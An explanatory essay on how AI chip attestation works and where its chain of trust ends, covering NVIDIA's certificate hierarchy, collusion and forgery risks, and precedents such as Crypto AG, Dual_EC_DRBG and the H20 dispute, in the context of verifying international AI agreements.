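# Roots of trust in AI chip attestation and who must ultimately be trusted

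## What chip attestation proves and where its chain of trust ends

In chip attestation, a processor produces a signed statement about its own identity, configuration and firmware (the low-level software that starts and controls the hardware). Someone far from the machine can use this statement to judge what the machine is and what it runs. A bank can use it to reject a compromised computer, and a cloud customer can use it to check a rented processor before sending it private data. Researchers in AI governance have proposed using attestation for a harder task, showing that a state is keeping an international agreement on AI.

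Suppose one state runs thousands of AI chips and has promised not to train models above a certain size. A rival state, which has never seen the chips, receives signed reports from them. Each report identifies a genuine chip running approved firmware, and every signature is valid. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, calls the state under scrutiny the prover and the state it has to convince the verifier. The verifier's reason to believe the signatures depends on the root of trust, the component or party whose honesty the rest of the chain assumes without checking.

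### The parts of a signed report

A digital signature needs a key pair, two mathematically linked numbers. The signer keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. Anyone with the public key can confirm that a message came from a holder of the private key and that nobody altered it on the way. The signature doesn't identify that holder, so the verifier also needs a certificate, which is a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to a particular device. A certificate authority signs these certificates. A higher authority may certify that authority's own key, but the verifier eventually has to accept a public key without a further certificate and store it as a starting point, called a trust anchor. A chip usually holds a long-lived device key, which establishes its identity, and an attestation key, which signs the reports. The device key certifies the attestation key.

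Cryptography is the strongest part of chip attestation. Harack and colleagues argue that cryptographic claims can be at least as reliable in practice as physical ones, since nearly all internet commerce already relies on them, and they expect replacement algorithms to serve the same functions once quantum computers arrive. The doubts about attestation concern who holds the keys and what the signing hardware actually does.

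A hash is a short digest of a file. Any change to the file changes the digest, and in practice nobody can construct a second file with the same digest. When a device starts up, it takes a hash of its firmware or configuration, called a measurement. The verifier compares the measurement with a reference value, the hash that approved firmware should give. A match shows that the device's firmware is identical to the approved firmware, but someone has to study the firmware itself to determine whether it is harmless.

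Two start-up procedures use these tools. Secure boot blocks system software that lacks an approved signature, while measured boot records what ran, good or bad, for someone else to judge. *RFC 9334*, an architecture document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues from the internet's main standards body, describes measured boot as a cascade. Code in read-only memory hashes the bootloader before starting it, the bootloader hashes the operating system's kernel before starting that, and each layer stores its result where the next cannot rewrite it. Nothing hashes the read-only code itself. NVIDIA, the American designer of many of the leading AI chips, added an on-chip root of trust and measured boot in its Hopper generation.

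A trusted execution environment is a part of a processor that is isolated from the machine's operator and can attest to what it runs. The industry sells the wider feature as confidential computing. Two parties can each send encrypted data to a program that both have read in advance, and receive only the agreed result, with a signature showing which program produced it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), reports that the UK AI Security Institute has piloted this with the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined to run confidential safety evaluations. This is attractive for a treaty because a verifier could test a model without the prover having to hand it over.

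### One report, from challenge to acceptance

A simplified exchange runs as follows. Real systems add steps, but each of these asks the verifier to assume something.

1. The verifier sends the chip a nonce, a random number that nobody could have predicted. The signed report must contain it, so the verifier knows that the signature is newer than the challenge. It assumes that the challenge reached the declared chip, and not some other machine with a copy of the key.
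2. The chip retrieves the measurements from its last start-up. Here the verifier assumes that the lowest layer of code hashed the firmware that actually runs, and not a clean copy kept for the purpose. The nonce does not help with this. It dates the signature, while the measurements may be months old.
3. The chip signs the measurements and the nonce with its attestation key. The assumption is that no copy of the key exists elsewhere and that the chip will sign only what its measuring code produced.
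4. The verifier checks the signature, then follows the certificates up to its trust anchor. It takes for granted that the certificate authority certified only keys locked inside genuine chips.
5. It looks for revocations, that is, declarations that a certificate or key is no longer acceptable. An empty result is worth something only if the party that publishes revocations learns of stolen keys and announces them.
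6. It compares the measurements with the reference values, assuming that those values describe firmware without a hidden function.
7. It accepts the report and relies on it until the next challenge. Nothing, it assumes, changes in between.

Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge the last weakness, which is that a device can change state the moment after it signs. A treaty would need more than attestation, since a prover could run approved firmware for the check and something else overnight. Baker and colleagues list remedies including a counter on the chip that advances with every clock cycle run without properly signed firmware, and electricity meters outside the chip that would reveal an interruption. The counter is only as trustworthy as the chip that contains it, while the meters provide a separate source of evidence.

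If every assumption holds, the verifier knows that a genuine chip started with approved firmware and signed a report after a known moment. NVIDIA similarly describes its own service as cryptographic proof that a GPU (the type of processor used for most AI work) is genuine and runs authentic NVIDIA firmware, where "authentic" means that the firmware came from NVIDIA.

Attesting a chip's firmware does not by itself show the size of a training run. To help verify an agreement, Baker and colleagues propose that the approved firmware log each workload and sign a certificate for it. Attesting the firmware would then make the log more credible. They note that a prover could evade this by connecting compliant chips to chips without the logging firmware and using those chips to move data unrecorded, so compliant chips would have to check one another's certificates. Chips that the prover never declared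 send no reports, and attestation offers little help in finding them.

### Trusted and verified, true and secret

In security engineering, a trusted component is one that people rely on without checking, and if it fails, the guarantee fails too. The word does not imply, as it does in everyday speech, that the component has earned confidence. Birkholz and colleagues similarly distinguish trust, a choice someone makes about a system, from trustworthiness, a quality of the system. They use "root of trust" mostly for components that someone has to vouch for because no evidence about them exists. A component is verified, by contrast, when the verifier has checked it by some means that the prover does not control.

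With attestation, a verifier who accepts the seven steps no longer has to trust the operator of thousands of machines, but does have to trust the much smaller group of people who made the chips, certified the keys and published the reference values. Whether this is an improvement depends on who those people are.

Integrity and confidentiality are also distinct. The verifier cares most about integrity, which is whether the report is true. Confidentiality is whether secrets stay secret, and it matters most to the prover, whose model weights, data and code sit on the chips. A flaw can damage one without the other. For example, if an attacker reads a model out of protected memory, the chip's measurements may still be accurate. But a leak of the signing key damages both, because whoever holds the key can forge reports.

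### Five places where the chain can end

The manufacturer can set the device key. According to *Nvidia Hopper H100*, a reference page from the software vendor Edgeless Systems, a private key is burned into the H100's fuses during production, and NVIDIA issues a certificate for the matching public key. If a factory generates keys outside the chip and copies them in, the keys need protection on the way. They can be encrypted, but then the encryption keys need protection too, a problem Birkholz and colleagues call recursive. In practice, factories end the recursion with physical security, which in some cases means only locked doors and limited access.

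A physically unclonable function, or PUF, derives a secret from random variation in the silicon, so the factory doesn't have to write one in. The secret may then never leave the chip. Someone must still record and certify the corresponding public key, and an attacker who substitutes their own key at that step gets a valid certificate for it. Harack and colleagues report serious open questions about the security of on-chip keys, including those derived from PUFs.

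If the chain ends at a certificate authority, the verifier must trust whoever controls the authority's signing key. That person can certify a key stored on an ordinary server, which can then sign reports that pass verification for a chip that does not exist. A verifier can reduce this risk by storing the keys of individual devices instead of the authority's key, so that it accepts only chips on its own list. But it needs grounds for trusting each chip it adds, so it must still either ask the manufacturer or analyse the device.

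Tamper-resistant packaging matters because the prover has physical possession of the chip. The best-protected designs resist attempts to open the package, disturb the power supply or clock, or read secrets from power use or radio emissions. Weaker packaging may only be tamper-evident, meaning that it shows an attack took place but does not stop it. Baker and colleagues point out that tamper-evident features need random inspections, because a broken seal goes unnoticed until someone checks it.

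The chain of trust may therefore end with inspectors. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 set a precedent, since it allowed American and Soviet inspectors to visit far more sensitive places than data centres. Harack and colleagues think a walk through a data centre would expose few secrets to the naked eye, but they worry about scale. The world already has millions of AI chips, and frequent full inspection of all of them is infeasible, so they would reserve inspectors for an initial check of each site, re-checks after maintenance or a challenge, and random samples. Inspectors also can't see transistors, and Harack and colleagues judge it infeasible to verify the whole structure of a finished leading-edge chip without destroying it.

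Most real designs combine several of these. A report that depends on a factory key, a certificate authority and a sealed package needs all three to hold, so each addition is one more thing that can fail. Separate chains of trust instead make cheating harder. Harack and colleagues suggest running confidential computing alongside monitoring hardware in the data centre's network, each with its own root of trust. To cheat, a prover would then have to defeat both and keep the two false accounts consistent.

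### When the suppliers may be on the prover's side

Commercial attestation developed to address a different trust problem. A hospital that rents a GPU may distrust the cloud company, and perhaps the other customers on the same machine, but it does not usually suspect the chip's designer of conspiring with the cloud company to steal its records. The designer can therefore act as a neutral third party, and the seven steps work well under that assumption.

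Academic work on hardware security often assumes a dishonest factory but an honest designer who can say what the chip should look like. Under an agreement between rival states, there may be no honest designer, which would leave the verifier without a trusted reference to compare the chip against. Baker and colleagues consider cases in which a government coordinates designers, manufacturers, cloud providers and users against the verifier. Several of the computer security experts they interviewed said this differed from the threats they normally study.

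If the parties behind the attestation all collude, they can produce a false report in which every signature is valid. The certificate authority can certify keys held on a server. The designer can build the lowest layer of code to return the approved hash no matter what runs above it, or publish reference values for firmware with a concealed mode. If the verifier asks for a correction, the designer, which normally signs updates, can use one to install something worse.

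Baker and colleagues offer countermeasures in their working paper. The parties could revoke the designer's signing authority and have the verifier approve firmware instead. They could produce reference values together by emulating a compliant start-up on hardware that both accept. For code that measures itself, the verifier might have to strip a sample of chips layer by layer and read the memory that stores the code. Baker and colleagues treat these as research problems, some of them ambitious, and expect current on-chip security features to be breakable. Existing products also give outsiders little to examine. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) describes NVIDIA's confidential computing for GPUs as proprietary, highly complex and hard to inspect.

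How persuasive a manufacturer's certificate is to a verifier depends partly on the chip's nationality. If China is verifying American chips in American data centres, the designer and the operator answer to the same government. The United States is in the same position when it verifies Chinese chips in Chinese data centres. If the United States is verifying American chips in Chinese data centres, it may find the certificate quite persuasive, but China has to wonder what else the chips can do. The same certificate can therefore be good evidence to one government and nearly worthless to another, so a reciprocal agreement needs evidence that both can accept.

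Assuming that a verifier must guard against collusion on this scale is not evidence that any company has agreed to it. Such collusion would involve many people, any of whom might reveal it. States can also demand what no cloud customer gets, such as site visits, oversight of manufacturing, and chips to take apart.

There are four main positions on where the chain of trust should end. Supporters of existing commercial attestation would end it at the chip's manufacturer, which already supplies the keys, certificates and reference values. Their critics say only that no state should rely on a manufacturer answerable to a rival government, however good its engineering. Advocates of joint development want rival states to design the security hardware together and check each other's copies of it. Others would rely on inspectors and on monitoring devices simple enough for both sides to examine, instead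 of on the AI chip.

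## The case for trusting the chip's manufacturer

Only the manufacturer of an AI chip knows its whole design, and supporters of commercial attestation see this as a reason to end the chain of trust there. Gu and colleagues, from IBM and Ohio State University, describe the results of researchers' attempts to secure GPUs without the manufacturer's help. Graviton, proposed in 2018, required changes to the part of the GPU that processes commands. Because NVIDIA's chips are proprietary, it could be tested only in emulation. HIX, proposed a year later, changed the connection between the GPU and the rest of the computer, but it did not protect against hardware attacks on that connection or on the GPU's memory.

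NVIDIA could change the silicon and firmware directly, and it had been hardening both for several generations before it offered attestation. It began authenticating its GPU firmware with the Volta design. Over the next two generations it added encrypted firmware, a way to revoke old versions, and defences against fault injection, in which an attacker disturbs a chip to make it skip a check. A state that wanted a replacement would have to repeat much of this work on a design it had never seen.

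The manufacturer's system also already exists. NVIDIA puts an identity key in every H100, so a verifier could begin with chips that are already in data centres. Customers rarely need to change their programs to use the protected mode, which slows those programs only slightly. When NVIDIA ran a Qwen language model with 397 billion parameters in this mode on its newer B300 GPUs, throughput fell by 1.0 to 7.5 per cent across fourteen test configurations. These are NVIDIA's own figures for running a finished model, and an agreement that limits training would need figures for training as well.

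Outsiders have also tested the system. CENSUS's *challenging the boundaries of cc* reports that the core attestation procedures worked as expected in a test of H100s on Google's cloud. Trusted computing more broadly has users who would lose money if it failed. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly half of the blocks on Ethereum, a large cryptocurrency network, now come from infrastructure that uses it. This is good evidence that the technology works when its makers are honest, but weak evidence about whether they are honest, because a cloud test could still have produced a valid signature if the manufacturer had been lying.

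Supporters of trusting the manufacturer point to its self-interest. Customers pay for attestation because they distrust whoever runs the machine. If someone proved that NVIDIA had certified a false chip, all of those customers would have reason to doubt their own chips, and the company could lose far more than it had gained. The strength of this argument depends on how a fraud would work, which in turn depends on how the H100 establishes its identity.

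### From the fused key to a running chip

The H100's identity begins with a private key stored in its fuses, tiny elements in the silicon that can be set once and never reset. Gu and colleagues call this key the Device Identity Key. According to their reconstruction, only SEC2, a security microcontroller on the chip, can read it.

Before the chip can attest to anything, its security processors must start in order, each checking the next. Gu and colleagues take this order from an NVIDIA engineer's answers in a developer forum thread, *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller*, and fill in the details from the driver's code.

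1. Some boards carry a separate security chip, Microchip's CEC1736, which NVIDIA calls an external root of trust. It starts first. It controls the flash memory that holds the firmware, and it authenticates the firmware of the next processor.
2. The Foundation Security Processor, on the GPU itself, checks the same firmware again using code in its own read-only memory.
3. The driver, running on the host computer, then hands over two pieces of firmware for the GPU System Processor, which manages the GPU. The Foundation Security Processor checks NVIDIA's signature on the first piece. Once running, the first piece checks the second.
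4. The GPU System Processor starts SEC2, which sets up the protected region of memory.

The chip should therefore refuse to run any altered firmware that an operator loads. This is a real obstacle for a prover acting alone, but not for NVIDIA, which holds the keys that sign the firmware.

### A signing key that depends on the firmware

The H100 signs its reports with an attestation key, and it derives this key partly from the firmware. Gu and colleagues describe the chip mixing a fused secret with measurements of particular firmware to produce the key pair. The technique follows the pattern of DICE, the Device Identifier Composition Engine, a standard from an industry body called the Trusted Computing Group. In general form:

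*s*₁ = F(*s*₀, H(*c*₁))

(private key, public key) = KeyGen(*s*₁)

Here *s*₀ is the fused secret and *c*₁ is the first piece of firmware that anyone can change. H is a hash function. F is a one-way function, so nobody who learns *s*₁ can recover *s*₀. KeyGen is a fixed procedure, so the same secret and firmware always give the same keys. If another layer of firmware follows, the chip repeats the step with *s*₂ = F(*s*₁, H(*c*₂)). The hardware locks *s*₀ away before any changeable code runs, so each layer sees only its own secret. Gu and colleagues do not give the exact function in the H100, so the formula shows the general pattern rather than NVIDIA's implementation.

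If an operator does get altered firmware to run, its hash differs from the approved firmware's, so *s*₁ and the key pair differ too. The altered firmware cannot sign with the approved firmware's key, because the chip never computes that key while the altered firmware is loaded. But the chip's device key might certify the altered firmware's own key, so the verifier still has to find out which firmware a given key belongs to.

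NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* explains that the company's BlueField-3 network processor creates two new certificates every time it starts. One contains a hash of the hardware configuration and the first changeable firmware. The other contains a hash of the firmware that runs afterwards, and the private key for this second certificate signs the measurements. A verifier who checks the certificates learns from the same signed data which key is in use and which firmware produced that key.

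DICE keeps the secret *s*₀ away from firmware, but it doesn't protect against anyone who already knows *s*₀, for instance from a copy kept at the factory. That person could hash the approved firmware, compute *s*₁ on a laptop and sign anything.

### Five certificates and 64 measurements

To check an H100, the verifier's software collects five certificates, each signed with the key that the next one certifies, up to the root certificate, which is signed with its own key.

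| Certificate | What it vouches for | Where the software gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation | The key that signs reports | The GPU |
| Device identity | The key in this particular chip | The GPU |
| Provisioner | The authority that signs device certificates | The driver |
| Model | An intermediate authority | The driver |
| Root | NVIDIA's root authority | The verifier's stored copy |

The driver also supplies a root certificate, but the software ignores it and uses the stored copy. Otherwise an operator could tamper with the driver, insert their own root and build a consistent chain beneath it. The software also checks with an NVIDIA service whether any certificate in the chain has been revoked.

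The software next checks the report, which contains 64 measurement records, each with a hash of some component or setting, and a block of data identifying the driver and firmware versions. It uses those versions to fetch reference files from NVIDIA, checks that the files carry valid NVIDIA signatures, and compares their hashes with those in the report. If any hash doesn't match, the GPU fails the check.

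Besides firmware, the measurements cover the fuses that control debugging, the firewalls that the chip sets up at start-up, and the state of its debug interfaces, according to *Hopper Confidential Computing* (Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud, 2023), a joint presentation by NVIDIA and Microsoft. Some values stay fixed for a session and others can change after start-up. The attestation report also records which of three modes the GPU is in. Without this entry, a verifier could confuse the protected mode with the developer mode, which uses the same software paths but with the protections off.

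The procedure is carefully engineered and leaves a dishonest operator few easy ways to cheat. But every check in it compares something against what NVIDIA supplied. NVIDIA describes itself as both the endorser, which vouches for the devices, and the provider of reference values for its networking products. It also fills both roles for the H100.

### Blackwell and Rubin

NVIDIA kept this arrangement in Blackwell, the generation after Hopper. It fuses a private signing key into each GPU at manufacture, and it says that software, firmware and the host system never have access to the key. The B200 and B300 extend the protected mode across up to eight GPUs and encrypt the links between them. On the Hopper systems that Gu and colleagues describe, GPUs sent data over those links unencrypted, for speed. Multi-GPU protection matters for any agreement about large training runs because training a leading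 model takes more than one GPU.

The start-up order has also changed. Gu and colleagues found code in NVIDIA's driver that lets SEC2 start the GPU System Processor on Blackwell, and they suspect that NVIDIA is consolidating early security work in SEC2. A careful description of one chip generation may therefore not apply to the next.

Blackwell systems also attest to the equipment around the GPUs. In the switch trays of its GB200 system, NVIDIA uses separate external root-of-trust chips for the management controller, a programmable logic chip, the processor's start-up firmware and the network switch. NVIDIA states that only the attesting components hold their own private keys, and that every certificate chain leads to an NVIDIA authority.

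NVIDIA's *NDIS Platform Root Certificate* lists a platform root, an intermediate authority and four issuing authorities for "VR NVL" switch trays, where VR presumably stands for Vera Rubin. More components now support attestation than on the H100, but the certificate chain for at least these switch trays still ends with NVIDIA.

### What outsiders could not inspect

Gu and colleagues could not look inside the GPU, so they studied the traffic going in and out. They added logging code to NVIDIA's open-source drivers, ran its closed-source programs with modified libraries, and compared what they saw with NVIDIA's patents, but their reconstruction has gaps.

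Sources disagree about which processor produces the signature. A 2023 talk assigned attestation to the Foundation Security Processor, while NVIDIA's patents assign it to SEC2. Microsoft also says SEC2 can generate the reports. In the forum thread, the NVIDIA engineer says that a partition of the GPU System Processor signs. Gu and colleagues consider the choice between the Foundation Security Processor and SEC2 irrelevant to security, because both are inside the trusted boundary. They are right for a cloud customer, but a state that wanted to take a few chips apart and examine the signing circuit would first have to know which circuit to look for.

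The control registers are a larger gap. These are small storage locations through which the host computer configures the GPU and reads its status. In protected mode, a firewall is supposed to hide most of them. Gu and colleagues wrote a program to read the whole 16-megabyte register space four bytes at a time, about 4.2 million reads, with protected mode off and then on. The share of reads that returned a value fell from 7.94 per cent with the mode off to 0.02 per cent, or 1,042 locations, with it on, while 99.78 per cent returned zero.

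NVIDIA doesn't publish what most of its registers do, and Gu and colleagues could not tell whether the 1,042 exposed ones are harmless. The host needs some access to manage the GPU. The zeros are also ambiguous, because a hidden register and an empty address both return zero. The experiment is good evidence that the firewall does what NVIDIA claims for the great majority of registers. It cannot rule out a register that leaks data or accepts a secret command, and the program only tried reading registers. Gu and colleagues asked NVIDIA to explain what the exposed registers are for.

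They also examined six routes that data takes between the CPU and the GPU. NVIDIA encrypts the driver's commands on one route but leaves much of the accompanying bookkeeping data in plain text, where a hostile host could change it to reorder, repeat or drop commands. Another route is used by CUDA, the software that most AI programs run on. The important code for that route is closed, so they could only speculate about its protections. They reported their findings to NVIDIA. None of these weaknesses lets anyone forge an attestation report, but they make a valid one weaker evidence of how the chip behaves afterwards.

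The guarantee excludes some attacks by design. Gu and colleagues assume an attacker who can control the host, intercept traffic, load different firmware and unplug the GPU. They exclude opening the package to probe the chip's internal wiring or the memory beside it, because they consider it difficult and likely to destroy the chip. NVIDIA lists physical attacks among the threats that the H100 addresses, but it leaves the GPU's main memory unencrypted and considers that memory safe only from "everyday physical attack tools". A state can afford better tools and the loss of some chips while learning to use them.

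The guarantee does not cover availability either. Whoever controls the host can stop a GPU from working, and it then sends no reports. A cloud customer would complain and move to another provider, but an agreement between states would have to specify what a missing report means and how many missing reports the prover may blame on broken equipment.

### How a false certificate passes every check

Suppose a state buys 10,000 GPUs, installs 8,000 at a declared site and sends the other 2,000 to a secret one. The verifier has seen the sales records and expects 10,000 chips to report. To account for the missing 2,000, someone with access to one of NVIDIA's provisioning authorities generates 2,000 key pairs on an ordinary server and signs a device identity certificate for each.

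The server now impersonates 2,000 GPUs. When the verifier sends a fresh random number, the server includes it in the report, along with the expected hashes copied from NVIDIA's reference files. The server can make up an attestation key and certify it with the invented device key, so it needs no fused secret or DICE derivation. The certificates chain to the real NVIDIA root, and the revocation service doesn't list them as revoked because nobody has reported them. The verifier runs the full procedure on all 10,000 reports and finds nothing wrong.

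NVIDIA writes that checking a device's certificate against NVIDIA's certificate authority "will verify that the device was manufactured by NVIDIA". That holds as long as NVIDIA signs certificates only for real chips and nobody else can use its signing key, but a hostile state would doubt both conditions.

*ZTEE*, an essay by Flashbots, a research organisation that works on Ethereum, identifies the same weakness in trusted execution environments generally. A fake certificate or a copied key can lead a user to send secrets to an attacker. The same mechanism would lead a treaty verifier to trust the wrong source rather than to disclose data, and someone would have to count the GPUs in person to find the missing ones.

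How likely this is depends partly on how many people can issue a certificate. NVIDIA (2026) describes the hierarchy of certificate authorities for a security chip in its switch trays. A company service stores and manages the root authority, and an intermediate authority is at NVIDIA's headquarters. Below it, provisioning authorities certify devices directly, with multiple instances for the manufacturing facilities. The H100's chain also has a provisioner that signs each device's certificate, but the switch-tray description does not establish where the H100's provisioners are.

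This layout makes sense for a factory that must certify many devices without contacting headquarters about each one. It also means that a forger who controls one provisioning authority doesn't need the root key. For the switch trays, a verifier would want to know where each facility is, which government has jurisdiction over it, who can operate the signing equipment, and whether anyone compares the number of certificates issued with the number of devices made.

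A rival state could not add its own authority to NVIDIA's external root-of-trust chips. NVIDIA provisions all of them with certificates that lead to an NVIDIA root, and states that "non-NVIDIA provided attestation certificates are not supported" (NVIDIA, 2026). However, the BlueField-3 network processor lets customers store their own certificate chains beside NVIDIA's. The restriction therefore looks like a product decision that NVIDIA could reverse, and a large enough group of governments might persuade it to.

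A second certificate, signed by the state, would serve the same purpose as a verifier's own list of accepted chips. The 2,000 invented GPUs would fail because they were never in a shipment that the state had examined. But the state would still be certifying keys that NVIDIA had put in the chips, and its signature would not rule out other copies of those keys.

### Whether the manufacturer would take the risk

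Flashbots distinguishes several ways to judge a system's security, including stating which parties have to be honest and estimating what an attack would cost. The reputation argument is an attempt to move from the first to the second. Under it, the verifier assumes only that dishonesty would be too expensive for NVIDIA.

A manufacturer that cares only about money will not commit fraud if p × L is greater than G, where G is what it gains from the fraud, L is what it loses if someone proves it, and p is the probability that someone does. If the loss is a thousand times the gain, a 1 in 500 chance of proof is enough to deter it, but no loss is large enough if the chance of proof is zero. Supporters tend to stress L, which could be enormous for a company that sells to most of the AI industry, but their case is weaker on p.

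Attestation by itself does little to raise p, since a false report looks exactly like a true one. But it does leave good evidence, because only a holder of the authority's key could have signed a certificate, and a verifier can store every certificate it receives. If inspectors later visit the site and cannot find the chip, the verifier can publish the certificate, and NVIDIA will have trouble denying that its key was involved. The reputation argument is therefore much weaker without physical inspection or some other way to catch a mismatch between certificates and chips.

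The company could also blame a forgery on a stolen key. NVIDIA (2023) maintains a page for reporting compromises of its device certificates, so it evidently considers key theft possible, and a forgery made with a stolen key is identical to one the company ordered. Customers might not care whether the company was robbed or lied, because an authority that loses control of its keys is hardly safer than a dishonest one. But a company that can plausibly claim theft might expect to be forgiven once it has replaced the keys, and that expectation lowers L.

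L also depends on what customers would do. A hospital whose records were never at risk may not care if NVIDIA deceives a foreign government. It has more reason to switch suppliers if the people who issued the false certificates could have deceived the hospital the same way, and if another company sells a comparable chip with attestation. A manufacturer with few competitors can survive a scandal that would put a smaller firm out of business.

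The company's owners would bear most of the loss from an exposed fraud, so this argument is strongest against fraud that the board would have to approve. An employee with access to a provisioning authority would bear almost none of that loss, and a foreign intelligence service could offer that employee far more than a salary. The verifier therefore needs evidence of controls against insiders, such as signing equipment that one person cannot operate alone and an outside audit of every certificate issued.

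The argument is strongest where the verifier keeps all the certificates and can physically check a random sample of chips, where customers can buy from another supplier, and where no single employee can issue a certificate. These conditions are demanding, but a treaty could establish most of them. A treaty would have more difficulty with a government that ordered the fraud, kept it secret and compensated the company if it came out, because the secrecy would lower p and the compensation would lower L.

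## The case against relying on a foreign manufacturer

Critics of commercial attestation hold that a state should accept no root of trust under a rival's jurisdiction. They can accept that NVIDIA's engineering is careful and that fraud would hurt its business. They worry that its government may give the company orders that no board would choose to follow, and may forbid anyone to disclose them. Two well-documented cases show how far governments have gone in interfering with security products.

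Crypto AG was a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to more than 120 governments. In 1970 the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, secretly bought the company together. It sold secure machines to friendly governments and rigged ones to many others. The rigged machines' output looked properly encrypted, but the agencies could break it far faster than the customers supposed. The BND left the partnership in the early 1990s, and the CIA stayed until 2018. Greg Miller revealed the details in *The Intelligence Coup of the Century*, a February 2020 *Washington Post* investigation with the broadcasters ZDF and SRF, using a classified history the CIA completed in 2004 and an oral history German intelligence officials compiled in 2008.

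Contrary to the reputation argument, the company survived public suspicion. Iran arrested one of its salesmen, Hans Bühler, in 1992 and held him for nine months on suspicion of spying, and his story reached the press after his release. Several governments suspended their contracts, but according to the CIA's history, Iran soon went back to buying the machines. The company lost some customers over the unproven suspicions, but the operation continued for another quarter of a century. The Soviet Union and China, the two governments with the most reason for suspicion, never bought the machines.

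Unlike Crypto AG, NVIDIA has public shareholders, a much larger workforce and thousands of customers who study its products. A rigged cipher machine also leaks secrets silently, whereas a false attestation report concerns a physical chip that an inspector can look for. The Crypto AG case shows that a secret of this kind can last for decades, but it is not evidence that any chipmaker is keeping one.

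The other case involved no secret owner. In 2006 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American standards agency, published a standard for generating random numbers. One of its methods, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the National Security Agency (NSA). The method uses two fixed points on an elliptic curve, P and Q, and a secret number *n* that changes at each step. If x() means the first coordinate of a point, then:

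output = x(*n*Q)

next secret = x(*n*P)

The standard printed P and Q but did not show how they were chosen. Suppose whoever chose them knew a number *d* for which P = *d*Q. That person could take an output, recover the point *n*Q, and multiply it by *d* to get *n*P, which gives the next secret and every later output. The real generator drops 16 bits from each output, so the attacker has to try about 65,000 possibilities, which is trivial for a computer.

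Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, two Microsoft cryptographers, pointed this out at a conference in 2007. They showed that a *d* must exist, but not that anyone had it. In September 2013 the *New York Times*, the *Guardian* and ProPublica reported, from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the NSA had worked to weaken encryption standards, and the *Times* connected this effort to the 2006 standard. NIST advised against using the method within days and removed it from the final revised standard in 2015. The claim that the NSA held *d*, the key to the trapdoor, rests on the leaked documents.

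This is a more uncomfortable precedent for attestation than Crypto AG because the whole design was public, yet experts could not tell from the standard whether anyone had *d*. If a chip used such a generator to create its keys, anyone who held *d* and saw some of the generator's other output might be able to recover those keys, even if the factory kept no copies.

### What a government can order

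A government that can compel a supplier by law may not need to own it or weaken a standard. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by a developer at the blockchain company Ritual, gives the example of national security letters. These are US government demands for records that come with a gag order, so the recipient cannot tell its customer. According to the essay, more than 11,000 were issued in 2023.

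The essay also suggests that such a letter could make a processor company disclose the signing keys of individual chips, because Intel and AMD "almost certainly" keep the root key material for every processor they ship, which they need to set the processors up. The essay labels this speculation, and applying it to NVIDIA would be a further inference. It is also doubtful that such a letter could compel a chipmaker to disclose its signing keys, since the statutes behind these letters cover only specific kinds of record, such as telephone subscribers' details and bank records.

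The US government has also used broader legal powers to demand private keys and signed software from companies. In 2013 the FBI obtained court orders requiring Lavabit, a small email provider, to surrender the private keys that protected all its customers' traffic, and the court barred its owner from discussing the matter. He closed the service instead. In 2014 an appeals court upheld a contempt finding against him on procedural grounds, leaving open whether the government could demand the keys. In 2016 a federal magistrate ordered Apple to write and sign a weakened version of the iPhone's software so that the FBI could get into one phone. Apple fought the order in public, and the government dropped the case after it found another way in.

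Neither case settled the law, but they show the two orders a hostile verifier would fear most, one to hand over a key and one to sign new firmware. Either would be enough to undermine attestation, especially if the key belonged to the certificate authority.

Chinese companies face at least comparable pressure. Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work and protect its secrets. Rules in force since September 2021 also require suppliers of network products to report security flaws to a government ministry within two days of learning of them. A Chinese chipmaker that found a flaw in its attestation firmware might therefore have to tell its government before any foreign verifier heard of it.

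The usual reply is that compulsion would be commercially ruinous. The Ritual essay quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on confidential computing at Google, as saying that one whistleblower could destroy a multi-billion-dollar business. She sees the purpose of confidential computing as making compelled disclosure too expensive. The essay accepts this for a cloud company and customers under the same legal system, but doubts that it applies when the machines are under a different one, as they always are for a treaty verifier.

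### The H20 dispute

On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned NVIDIA to raise these concerns about the H20, a less powerful chip that the company sold specifically in China. The regulator claimed that serious security problems with NVIDIA's chips had come to light, according to a statement quoted in TRT World's *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor security risks' in H20 chips* (2025). It noted that American lawmakers wanted tracking features in exported chips, and that American AI experts had described NVIDIA's tracking and remote shutdown technology as mature. It asked NVIDIA to explain the risks and submit documents.

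This was an allegation, and the statement does not identify a circuit, command or test result to support it. A proposal in Congress does not show that a chip has a given feature, and the H20 may lack tracking technology even if that technology is mature.

NVIDIA denied the allegation and set out its reasons in August in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. The company argued that a hidden control would be a single point of failure, help hackers, and damage trust in American technology. It cited the Clipper chip of 1993, an NSA encryption chip with built-in government access, in which researchers found serious flaws. It also distinguished optional software that a customer controls, such as a phone's "find my phone" feature, from a hardware control that the owner cannot remove.

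These are good reasons not to build a backdoor, and there is some historical support for them. In 2015 Juniper, a maker of network equipment, disclosed unauthorised code in its firewalls. Researchers found that an intruder had replaced the constant Q in Juniper's version of Dual_EC_DRBG, taking over what may have been another party's trapdoor. But the NSA had promoted that generator despite the same risk, so someone may have built a backdoor even if doing so would be foolish. NVIDIA's denial comes from the party under suspicion, and the regulator's statement comes from a government with its own interests.

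Those interests make what followed harder to interpret. By mid-August 2025 Chinese authorities had sent notices discouraging companies from using the H20, especially for government and national security work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). In January 2026 Chinese customs officials stopped shipments of the more powerful H200, according to Antena 3's *Peste un milion de comenzi în aer. China blochează cipurile AI H200*, which cited the *Financial Times*. Officials told Chinese companies to buy the chip only where strictly necessary and gave no explanation. By May, Antena 3's *Beijingul a interzis un cip Nvidia* reported that Beijing had blocked sales of both chips, although Washington had approved them.

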